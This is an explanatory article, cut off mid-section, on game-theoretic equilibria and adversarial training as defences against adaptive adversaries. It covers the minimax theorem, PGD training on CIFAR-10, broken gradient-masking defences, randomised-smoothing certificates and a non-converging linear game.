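# Game equilibria and adversarial training as defences against an adaptive adversary

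## Two kinds of worst-case guarantee

In machine learning, an adversary is anyone who chooses a system's inputs, or the moves it must respond to, in order to make it fail. Examples include a person who alters a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it and an opponent in a card game. Average performance on ordinary data is a poor guide to performance against adversaries, because they look for cases that ordinary data rarely contain. A worst-case guarantee is a bound on the damage that holds whatever the adversary does within stated limits. These limits, called the threat model, cover the adversary's actions, knowledge and resources.

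The two main ways to seek a worst-case guarantee are to train a single model to withstand every small change from a fixed set, which is called adversarial training, and to use game theory to find a strategy that no opposing strategy can beat. The two are mathematically similar because both minimise a maximum, and people often speak of them as if they were one method. Both aim for a stronger guarantee than the very common practice of training on a list of known attacks.

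### What the maximum runs over

Suppose a developer collects a thousand altered images that fooled last year's classifier, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. The new classifier will probably get those thousand right, but that doesn't guarantee it will resist images computed to fool it, because its weak spots may be different. The developer chose the attacks before the new model existed, and the training objective averages the loss over the enlarged training set without maximizing it over possible attacks.

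Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set their method against this practice of defending "only against specific known attacks". They begin with a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, for instance every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount, and then train for

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

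In the formula, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image with the correct label $y$, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For given weights, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change $\delta$ can cause on each image. The outer minimum is over the weights, and makes this worst-case loss as small as possible on average over the data $\mathcal{D}$. Since the most harmful change depends on the weights, training has to recompute the attack at every step.

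If the loss is small for every $\delta$ in $S$, then by definition no allowed attack fools the network. But the maximum loss is hard to find because a neural network's loss has many local peaks, so in practice a search procedure approximates it. Mądry and colleagues found in their experiments that these peaks had similar heights, though they grant that isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

An opponent with a policy of its own is a different object. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that tells an agent what to do in each situation. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts learning in an environment whose dynamics are fixed with learning among other decision-makers, where each agent's return depends on the policies that the others choose. Against one such opponent the objective becomes

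$$\min_{p}\ \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p,\; b\sim q}\big[L(a,b)\big].$$

The defender picks a mixed strategy $p$, a set of probabilities over actions, and draws the action $a$ from it. The opponent does the same with $q$ and $b$. In a Markov game, where play runs over many steps and everyone's actions together decide the rewards and the next state, $a$ and $b$ become whole policies, so the maximum is over complete plans. One such plan is "bluff early and fold late", which no small change to a single input can express.

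In both formulas the minimum is on the outside, so the defender commits first and the adversary responds. The defender commits to one model in adversarial training and to a set of probabilities in the game objective.

### Two doors

A guard can stand at only one of a building's two doors each night. The first door leads to something worth 3 to a thief, and the second to something worth 1. The thief tries one door, gets nothing if the guard is there, and otherwise takes what is behind it. The guard loses whatever the thief gains, so this is a zero-sum game.

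| Guard's loss | Thief tries the first door | Thief tries the second door |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at the first door | 0 | 1 |
| Guard at the second door | 3 | 0 |

A guard who always stands at the first door loses 1 a night to a thief who adapts, because the thief goes to the second. Going there is the thief's best response, the strategy that does best against a given, fixed strategy of the other side. A guard who always stands at the second door loses 3, so the least a guard can lose by always standing at the same door is 1.

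Suppose the guard tries to learn from the thefts. The thief has been using the second door, so the guard moves there. The thief switches to the first door, the guard follows, and the thief goes back to the second. These alternating best responses cycle for ever. Averaging over the cycle does not help the guard either. The guard spends half the nights at each door, and a guard who matched that average by tossing a fair coin every evening would lose 1.5 on average to a thief who always tries the first door, which is worse than never having moved.

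The cycle matters because adversarial training has the same form. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes it as alternating best responses, repeatedly finding the worst perturbations for the current model and refitting the model to them. Real training takes small steps rather than complete best responses, so it doesn't necessarily cycle, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it won't.

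If the guard stands at the first door with probability $p$, a thief who tries that door takes $3(1-p)$ on average, and one who tries the second takes $p$. Both amounts equal 0.75 when $p = 3/4$. If $p$ is lower, the thief takes more than 0.75 on average at the first door, and if $p$ is higher, he does so at the second. Guarding the first door with probability 3/4 therefore limits the average loss to 0.75, and no other probability does as well.

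The thief can also guarantee an average of 0.75, wherever the guard stands, by trying the first door one night in four. Since the guard can hold the average loss to 0.75, that number is the value of the game, the average result that each side can guarantee itself. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined it for any finite number of players as a set of strategies, each of which is a best response to the rest. Nash observed that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected result, while the equilibria of other games can give different ones.

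A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the opponent's best response than the value of the game. It is 0 for the three-in-four guard, 0.25 for always standing at the first door, 0.75 for the fair coin, and 2.25 for always standing at the second door. Researchers often report the sum of both players' exploitabilities, called the "exploitability gap" or "duality gap", which is zero exactly when the two strategies form an equilibrium.

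### Who commits first

Without randomisation the order of play decides everything in this game. If the guard has to name a door first, the guard loses 1. If the thief has to name one first, the thief gets nothing. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixed strategies close this gap completely. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\ L(p,q)\;=\;\max_{q}\min_{p}\ L(p,q),$$

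where $L(p,q)$ is the expected loss when the players use the mixed strategies $p$ and $q$. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, remark on how odd it is, since one would expect whoever chooses last, knowing the other's strategy, to have the advantage. The guard can pin the three-in-four rule to the wall and lose nothing by it. What has to stay secret is tonight's draw.

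In Stackelberg play, one side openly commits to a strategy and the other responds. It is the usual model for guards and patrols. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard reason: an attacker can watch the defender over time, so the defender can build a reputation for choosing actions with particular probabilities. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) describe two deployed systems that work this way, one for police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport and one for assigning US air marshals to flights. They note that Stackelberg and Nash solutions agree in finite two-player zero-sum games. In other games, the order of moves can matter a good deal. In one of their small examples, a player earns 2.5 by committing in advance but 1 when both sides move at once.

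Image classification can have the same structure as the doors. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) place one class of data at 0 on a line, split the other class equally between −1 and 1, and let the attacker shift any point by up to 1. They consider two simple classifiers, each of which errs on a quarter of the undisturbed data and on all of it under attack. Tossing a coin to choose between them lowers the worst-case error to three quarters, because the attacker has to push a point at 0 either left or right, and each push fools only one of the classifiers. The attacker knows the odds of the coin but not how it landed. More generally, Meunier and colleagues proved that if both sides may randomise, and the loss meets mild conditions, the achievable error is the same whichever side commits first.

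How often randomising helps a classifier depends on the attacker one assumes. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better in the worst case. Balcan and colleagues point out that the attacker in that work perturbs an input only when doing so would change the prediction, whereas the attacker in standard adversarial training always perturbs it.

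Ordinary adversarial training produces a single deterministic network, and the minimax theorem does not automatically extend to it. The usual proofs require the loss to be convex in the minimising player's choice and concave in the maximising player's, and any mixture of two permitted strategies to be permitted too. Probabilities over doors meet these conditions, but the weights of a neural network generally do not. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives an example in which, without these conditions, the order of commitment changes the loss. One player picks $x$ to minimise $(x-y)^2$ and the other picks $y$ to maximise it, both between −1 and 1. If the player choosing $x$ commits first, the best choice is 0 and the loss is 1. If that player moves second, copying $y$ reduces the loss to 0.

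### Regret, and why averages settle

With two doors, one line of algebra gives the equilibrium. In larger games, Freund and Schapire note, the table of losses may be unknown or too big for linear programming, the standard method. A player can instead learn the odds by playing repeatedly. External regret measures the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the same moves by the opponent.

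The guard who chased the thief from door to door has large regret. If the thief responds each time to the guard's new position, the guard loses 1 and 3 on alternate nights, an average of 2. By staying at the first door throughout, the guard would have lost 1 on half of those nights and nothing on the others, an average of 0.5. The regret is therefore 1.5 a night, and it doesn't shrink however long the game continues.

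Freund and Schapire analyse a rule that does much better. The guard keeps a weight for each door. After each night the guard multiplies every door's weight by a factor that is smaller the more that door would have cost, and the next night's probabilities are proportional to the weights. For $n$ options, losses between 0 and 1 and $T$ rounds, a suitable choice of factor keeps the average regret below

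$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{T}}+\frac{\ln n}{T}.$$

For stakes of 3, the bound is about 0.37 a night after 100 nights and 0.036 after 10,000. It holds against any thief, even one who knows each night's probabilities before choosing a door.

Low regret on both sides leads to equilibrium by a short piece of bookkeeping. Write $R_{\text{guard}}$ and $R_{\text{thief}}$ for the two regrets after $T$ nights, and add them. What the guard actually lost enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is the most that the thief could have taken with one fixed strategy against all the guard's nights, minus the least that the guard could have lost with one fixed strategy against all the thief's nights. Expected loss is linear in the probabilities, so facing the guard's nightly mixtures one after another pays the same, on average, as facing their average $\bar p$ every night.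 The same goes for the thief's average $\bar q$. Hence

$$\max_{q} L(\bar p,q)-\min_{p}L(p,\bar q)=\frac{R_{\text{guard}}+R_{\text{thief}}}{T},$$

an identity that *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) takes as its starting point. The left-hand side is the exploitability of the two average strategies added together. If both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, it goes to zero.

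All of this concerns the players' average strategies; the strategies they use in any given round may keep cycling forever. *Online Learning* gives a two-variable example in which the running averages converge to the solution but the moves never do. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a comparison of algorithms on small games. Methods that average their play converged in the matrix games, while unregularised methods that keep only the latest strategy cycled.

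Averaging strategies is trivial when they are tables of probabilities, but *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) observes that nobody has a clear way to average policies represented by neural networks. Requiring the latest strategy itself to converge can take much longer. When players see only their own losses, never the opponent's moves, the exploitability of the average strategies can shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds, but the paper proves that no method can guarantee better than $T^{-1/4}$ for the strategies actually in play. At that slower rate, a tenfold improvement takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. In the example of the doors, the difficulty is that as the guard approaches three nights in four, both doors give the thief nearly the same return, so the thief's takings carry almost no information about which door to prefer.

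A guard with low regret also does better than an equilibrium guard against a predictable thief. If the thief tries the first door every night, a guard who plays the three-in-four equilibrium strategy keeps losing an average of 0.75 a night, while a guard with low regret shifts towards the first door and soon loses almost nothing.

### A third door

Suppose the building has a third door, worth 6, that the guard's model omits. The three-in-four strategy is still an exact equilibrium strategy for the two-door game, with an exploitability of zero, but the thief walks through the third door and takes 6 every night. The bound of 0.75 applies only to the first two doors, and further computation on the two-door game would not have revealed the problem. Once the guard adds the third door to the model, the optimal strategy is to guard it two nights in three, the first door one night in three, and the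 second door never. The value of this larger game is 2. In adversarial training, the third door corresponds to any change to the input that lies outside $S$.

So the adversary's real options must all be in the model. The guarantee has other conditions, and each can fail by itself.

The guarantee for a randomised strategy holds only if the adversary cannot see the draw. If the thief can see where the guard is standing each night, the three-in-four strategy loses 1 on three nights out of four and 3 on the fourth, an average of 1.5. Randomising is then worse than always standing at the first door, which loses only 1.

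If the game is not zero-sum, the guard's equilibrium strategy may not cap the guard's loss at its equilibrium value. The three-in-four strategy still caps the loss whatever the thief wants, because the calculation uses only the guard's losses. Suppose the thief values both doors at 1, while the guard still stands to lose 3 at the first door or 1 at the second. In equilibrium, the guard now tosses a fair coin, which leaves the thief indifferent between the doors, and the thief tries the first door one night in four. The guard loses 0.75 on average, as before. But the thief can go to the first door every night without reducing his own expected gain, and this doubles the guard's average loss to 1.5. Korzhyk and colleagues note that real security problems are seldom zero-sum, partly because attackers care about things that may matter little to the defender, such as the cost of an attack or its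 propaganda value.

The equilibrium guarantee requires exactly two players, because with three or more, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects its owner when several others change their strategies together. The guarantee also covers only the average loss. Against a thief who always tries the first door, a guard who watches that door with probability three in four loses nothing on most nights and 3 on the rest, an average of 0.75. Whether that average is the right summary depends on whether the owner can survive losing 3 in one night.

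### Three ways to adapt

An adaptive adversary chooses the attack after studying the defence. That description covers several activities, and a defence that withstands one may fail against another.

The simplest way for an adversary to adapt is to choose the attack after seeing the defence. For example, the thief reads the guard's rule and then picks a door, or an attacker downloads a classifier and computes the perturbation that hurts it most. Both objectives account for this because they take the maximum over attacks after the defender has committed. Adversarial training covers only perturbations within $S$, and only as well as its search procedure finds the most harmful ones.

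An attacker may instead retrain against the defence. A thief who cannot read the rule can still make a few hundred attempts on a guard whose habits do not change, and keep whatever works. In machine learning, this means training a new attacking policy against a frozen copy of the finished system. In principle, such an attacker can do no better than the best response, so an exact equilibrium also covers this case, provided that the model includes everything the attacker can do. In games too large to compute a best response, retraining is often the only practical way to look for one. A successful attack proves that the defence is at least that exploitable, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker needed more training.

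A thief can also react during play, choosing tonight's door based on where the guard stood on earlier nights. This gains nothing against a guard who draws afresh each night with fixed odds of three in four, because past draws carry no information about the next one. The thief can gain more against a guard who is still learning, because each visit also affects where the guard will stand the next night. External regret does not capture that influence, because it compares the guard's choices with the alternatives while holding the thief's moves fixed, although a thief who reacts would have moved differently if the guard had.

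## Image classifiers trained against small perturbations

The most common test of adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. The attacker knows the network's weights and may change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, normally too little for a person to notice. Researchers write this threat model as $\ell_\infty$ with a limit of 8/255, where $\ell_\infty$ means the largest change to any single value. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly under attack, and its clean accuracy is the share it labels correctly when the images are unaltered.

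### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that raises the network's loss. On CIFAR-10, one round of training goes like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and shift every colour value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, which shows whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss.
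3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, however steep or shallow the slope.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, pull it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has made seven moves.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels, and go on to the next batch.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the update

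$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha=2$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the pulling back, or projection, onto the allowed set. A colour value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it moves to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and there it stays.

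Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, although different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this if the attack has found the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Under those conditions, a weight change that lowers the loss at that maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, but this doesn't show that alternating between attack and retraining must settle.

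The strength of the training attack matters a great deal. A network trained with a single large step instead of several small ones overfitted to the narrow range of images that such a step produces, and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters, since small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and 45.8% under twenty.

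### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Those last three numbers are for the same network under different attacks. An attack may miss a harmful change to an image, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and a better attack can lower it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this also affects training. The loss found by an approximate attack is at most the true worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

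Mądry and colleagues at first wrote of a guarantee against "any adversary". In the version published in 2018, they changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", meaning attackers who follow gradients. They conjectured that no such attacker would do much better than PGD, and the conjecture has held up well so far. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists their network's accuracy as 44.04% under a stronger set of attacks.

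### Defences that hid the gradient

Many other defences of the period did much worse. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all presented as resistant to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradient. PGD follows the gradient to find images that fool the network, so obscuring it stops PGD even though those images still exist.

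If a defence cleans up each image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it, the gradient through the filter is missing or meaningless. But the filter's output looks much like its input, so the attacker can run the whole system forwards as normal and compute the gradient as if the filter did nothing. Against defences that transform the image at random, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Such attacks reduced the accuracy of four of the seven defences to 0%, two to below 10%, and one to 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the seven offered as an option. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

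Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests proved insufficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen newer defences they examined, almost all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. A common mistake in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had broken another defence without adapting it to the new one. They also found that several defences that added a new mechanism to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack produces a weak model.

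Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but a standard attack can still serve as a minimum test for every defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack for this purpose. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a defender cannot tune them badly. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed dramatically on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

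RobustBench reports both AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and the two sometimes differ. MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. This appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the leaderboard's best network from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that replaced the new operation's gradient lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the original figure. Another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the attack computed its images on the older network from which the defence had been built.

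### What the current record costs

The best network on the leaderboard, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its training used 300 million synthetic images from generative models and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Each update takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one because the training loop includes a ten-step attack.

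To see how far more computation could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. With perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. Translated into accuracy, this puts the ceiling at about 90%. Matching people would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, which they put at about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

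People don't classify all the attacked images correctly either. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 that had fooled the network. Assuming they would have labelled all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full set is 90.46%. Three people is a small panel, but this estimate agrees with the ceiling from the fitted curves. In 727 of the images, the picture no longer convincingly showed the object in its label, and some clearly looked like something else. An attack within the 8/255 limit can therefore change the correct answer, which the limit is supposed to prevent. Excluding those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human average is 96.46%.

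*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, published in 2025 by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported 74.97% robust accuracy, compared with 73.71% for the leaderboard's best network. Its network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, and had 95.76% clean accuracy. The team trained it for 10,000 passes at about three updates a second on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. If a pass means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, training took about 43 hours. A smaller transformer trained for 2,000 passes reached 71.31% robust accuracy.

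Training against small perturbations also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with normally trained ones. On average, the robust networks were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, which reaches 99.5%. The leaderboard's best robust network misclassifies 6.3% of unmodified images, about 13 times the best ordinary network's error rate of 0.5%. Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often a system will face an attacker.

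### Robust overfitting

The training objective also contains an average over all images of the relevant kind, which training can only estimate from the images it has. This causes surprisingly little trouble in ordinary deep learning, where longer training usually helps. In adversarial training, however, robustness on new images can fall while robustness on the training images keeps rising, which researchers call robust overfitting.

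Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, traced the onset to the routine step of reducing the learning rate partway through training. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Robust accuracy stayed roughly level on both sets of images when they kept the rate constant, but the two accuracies diverged as soon as they cut it, whether early or late.

One explanation treats training as a game between the network's trainer and the attacker. Smaller updates let the trainer fit finer detail, until the network can memorise the attacked training images and the attacker can no longer fool it with them. To check this, researchers kept altered images that had fooled the network at the 60th pass and tried them again after the 150th. The network classified most of them correctly with the cut in update size, but fewer than a quarter without it.

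Memorising altered training images can also make a network easier to attack. An attack might make a training photograph of a cat pass for a dog by adding a faint texture typical of dogs. A network that memorises the altered photograph learns to associate that texture with "cat". An attacker can then get the answer "cat" for a new photograph of a dog by strengthening the texture already in it, which is easier than adding features from another class. If this is right, cat-to-dog errors on training images before the learning rate is cut should correlate with dog-to-cat errors on test images afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, and it stayed close to zero when they did not cut the learning rate.

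They largely removed robust overfitting by reducing the learning rate less sharply, restraining the trainer in other ways and strengthening the training attack. More data also helps, which is one reason the record-setting networks use so many synthetic images. When fitting their curves, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the networks on nearly every image only once, so the networks had little opportunity to memorise the images. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports robust overfitting even in networks designed to come with proofs of robustness, and adds synthetic images to reduce it.

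### Certificates from random noise

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a proof gives a lower bound. One small network on RobustBench has an upper bound of 32.64% and a lower bound of 32.24%, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing gives proofs for much larger networks by changing what the classifier does. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

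$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the leading answer, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$. The distance is Euclidean ($\ell_2$), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

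If nothing is known about the runner-up, $p_B$ can be set to its upper bound, $1-p_A$, and the formula reduces to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The formula takes this form because moving the image moves all its noisy copies with it, and the votes change fastest when the boundary between two answers is a flat plane at right angles to the movement. In that worst case, a move of length $d$ cuts the leading answer's share of the votes to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d=R$.

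The exact value of $p_A$ is impossible to compute for a network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of the image and takes a lower bound on $p_A$ that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 90,000 of the copies are classified as "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897, $\Phi^{-1}(0.897)$ is about 1.265, and $R$ is about 0.316. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about 0.95, because a finite sample cannot show that $p_A$ equals 1.

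The certificate covers every attacker who stays within that distance of that image, whatever the search method, computing power or knowledge of the weights. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adapting to the defence within that region. But the region is small. A radius of 0.316 allows a change of 80 out of 255 to one colour value, or of about 1.5 to each of the 3,072 values. An attacker who changes every value by 8 moves the image by 1.74, far outside the certified region. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no certificate based on the vote shares alone can cover a larger region that contains this one. As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate concerns only whether the classifier's answer stays the same, so the certified answer may be wrong.

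Running a network 100,000 times for one certificate takes a lot of computation. Brau and colleagues favour networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate $L$. A single run is then enough to calculate the $\ell_2$ radius, which is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $L\sqrt{2}$. Accuracy is still the main weakness of these networks. One in the *LipNeXt* comparison has a clean accuracy of 81.6%, and its certified accuracy falls from 70.6% to 42.5% as the required radius grows.

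### Changes of another kind

Neither approach establishes what happens when the attacker makes a change that the threat model omits. Mądry and colleagues tested this on their own networks. They had trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit. The network kept considerable resistance to attacks limited by Euclidean distance, which were not part of its training, but that result was not typical. Drawing on later tests, Athalye and colleagues describe the protection that $\ell_\infty$ training gives under other measures of distance as limited. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists the failure to transfer between threat models among the method's main weaknesses.

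Networks withstand accidental image damage more easily than deliberate attacks. In a separate RobustBench ranking for common corruptions, one large network trained only against $\ell_2$ attacks scored 94.74% on clean images and 87.68% on corrupted ones. A smaller network trained on a mixture of ordinary image distortions scored 86.60% on the corrupted images. Nobody chose those corruptions to fool a particular network, so these results are poor evidence of how well a network would withstand a new kind of deliberate attack.

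*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues as one that breaks certified classifiers. The attack makes changes that are large in Euclidean distance but smooth enough to look natural, such as a gentle shift in colour, so that the classifier gives the altered image the wrong label with a large certified radius. The certification theorem still holds, because the altered image lies outside the region certified around the original, but a user who takes a large radius as a sign that nobody has tampered with the image will be misled.

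## A linear classifier for which alternating training never settles

When an adversarially trained deep network fails, it is hard to tell whether the search missed the worst perturbation or whether alternately attacking and refitting is itself at fault. Balcan and colleagues studied a game in which both sides can compute their best responses exactly, so any failure must come from the alternation. They proved that the alternation may never settle, even though the game has an equilibrium and the equilibrium classifier is robust.

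### The game

Each example has a label $y$, either +1 or −1, and a list of numerical features $x_1,\dots,x_d$. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ in class +1 and $-\mu_i$ in class −1, and within each class the features are independent of one another. The attacker knows the label and may shift each feature by up to a budget $\varepsilon$. The defender chooses the weights to minimise

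$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 1-y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2,$$

and the attacker chooses the shifts $\delta$ to maximise it. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero if the total has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The second term, called regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

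If a feature's weight is positive, the attacker's best response is to lower that feature by $\varepsilon$ in class +1 and raise it by $\varepsilon$ in class −1. If the weight is negative, the attacker does the opposite. Every example in a class therefore gets the same shift.

Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$ and robust otherwise. The attacker can cancel or even reverse the difference between the class means on a non-robust feature.

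### A weight that changes sign every round

Suppose the budget is 0.5. In class +1, a weak feature has mean 0.2 and a strong feature has mean 1, and class −1 is the mirror image. A classifier fitted to unaltered data gives both features positive weights. The attacker and the defender then take turns, with the attacker starting from the original data every time.

| Round | Weak feature's mean under attack | Its new weight | Strong feature's mean under attack | Its new weight |
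|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | negative | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | positive |
| 2 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | positive | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | positive |
| 3 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | negative | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | positive |

In the first round, the attack makes low values of the weak feature typical of class +1, so the refitted classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the feature the other way, raising its mean to 0.7, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. The strong feature keeps its sign because a shift of 0.5 cannot carry its mean past zero. Averaging over the cycle doesn't help, just as it didn't help the guard who chased the thief from door to door. The two pushes on the weak feature cancel, which leaves its mean at 0.2, the same as without an attack.

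Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. The weights could still converge by shrinking towards zero as they alternate, so their non-convergence theorem adds conditions on the data. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$ and its opposite otherwise. The other features are weak, with bounded variances and means that are positive but below half the budget. If there are enough weak features and $\lambda$ is large enough, the weights never converge.

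The condition on the means ensures that the attack leaves a weak feature at least as informative as before, but in the opposite direction. In the example, the mean changes from 0.2 to −0.3. The number of weak features matters because together they can outweigh the strong one. Heavy regularisation limits how much of their noise enters the total. If the strong feature is right 70% of the time and the weak features have a standard deviation of 1, the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be above about 5.6, however many weak features there are.

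### The equilibrium

The game does have an equilibrium in which neither side randomises. There, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the whole budget, but each non-robust feature only by its own mean. In the example, the strong feature's mean falls from 1 to 0.5 and the weak feature's from 0.2 to 0.

A feature that has mean zero in both classes and is independent of all the others adds only noise to a linear classifier, so the defender's best response is to give it zero weight. Once the weight is zero, the attacker gains nothing by changing the shift from 0.2. Shifting by the full 0.5 would not hurt the attacker immediately, but it would give the defender a reason to use the feature again, with a negative weight.

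At any equilibrium, the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. If it gave one a positive weight, the attacker's best response would make that feature misleading on average, and the defender would do better to drop it. Balcan and colleagues also proved that all equilibria of the game share the same classifier.

The definition of robustness depends only on the class means, which is appropriate for this game but not for classifiers in general. Balcan and colleagues note that a feature can have the same mean in both classes but distributions so different that no allowed shift could make one class look like the other. Conversely, a feature counts as robust if its class means differ by 2.1 times the attacker's budget, even though an attacker may be able to make the two distributions almost coincide.

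### The same objective without the alternation

Because the worst shift has a known formula, the defender can put it straight into the objective:

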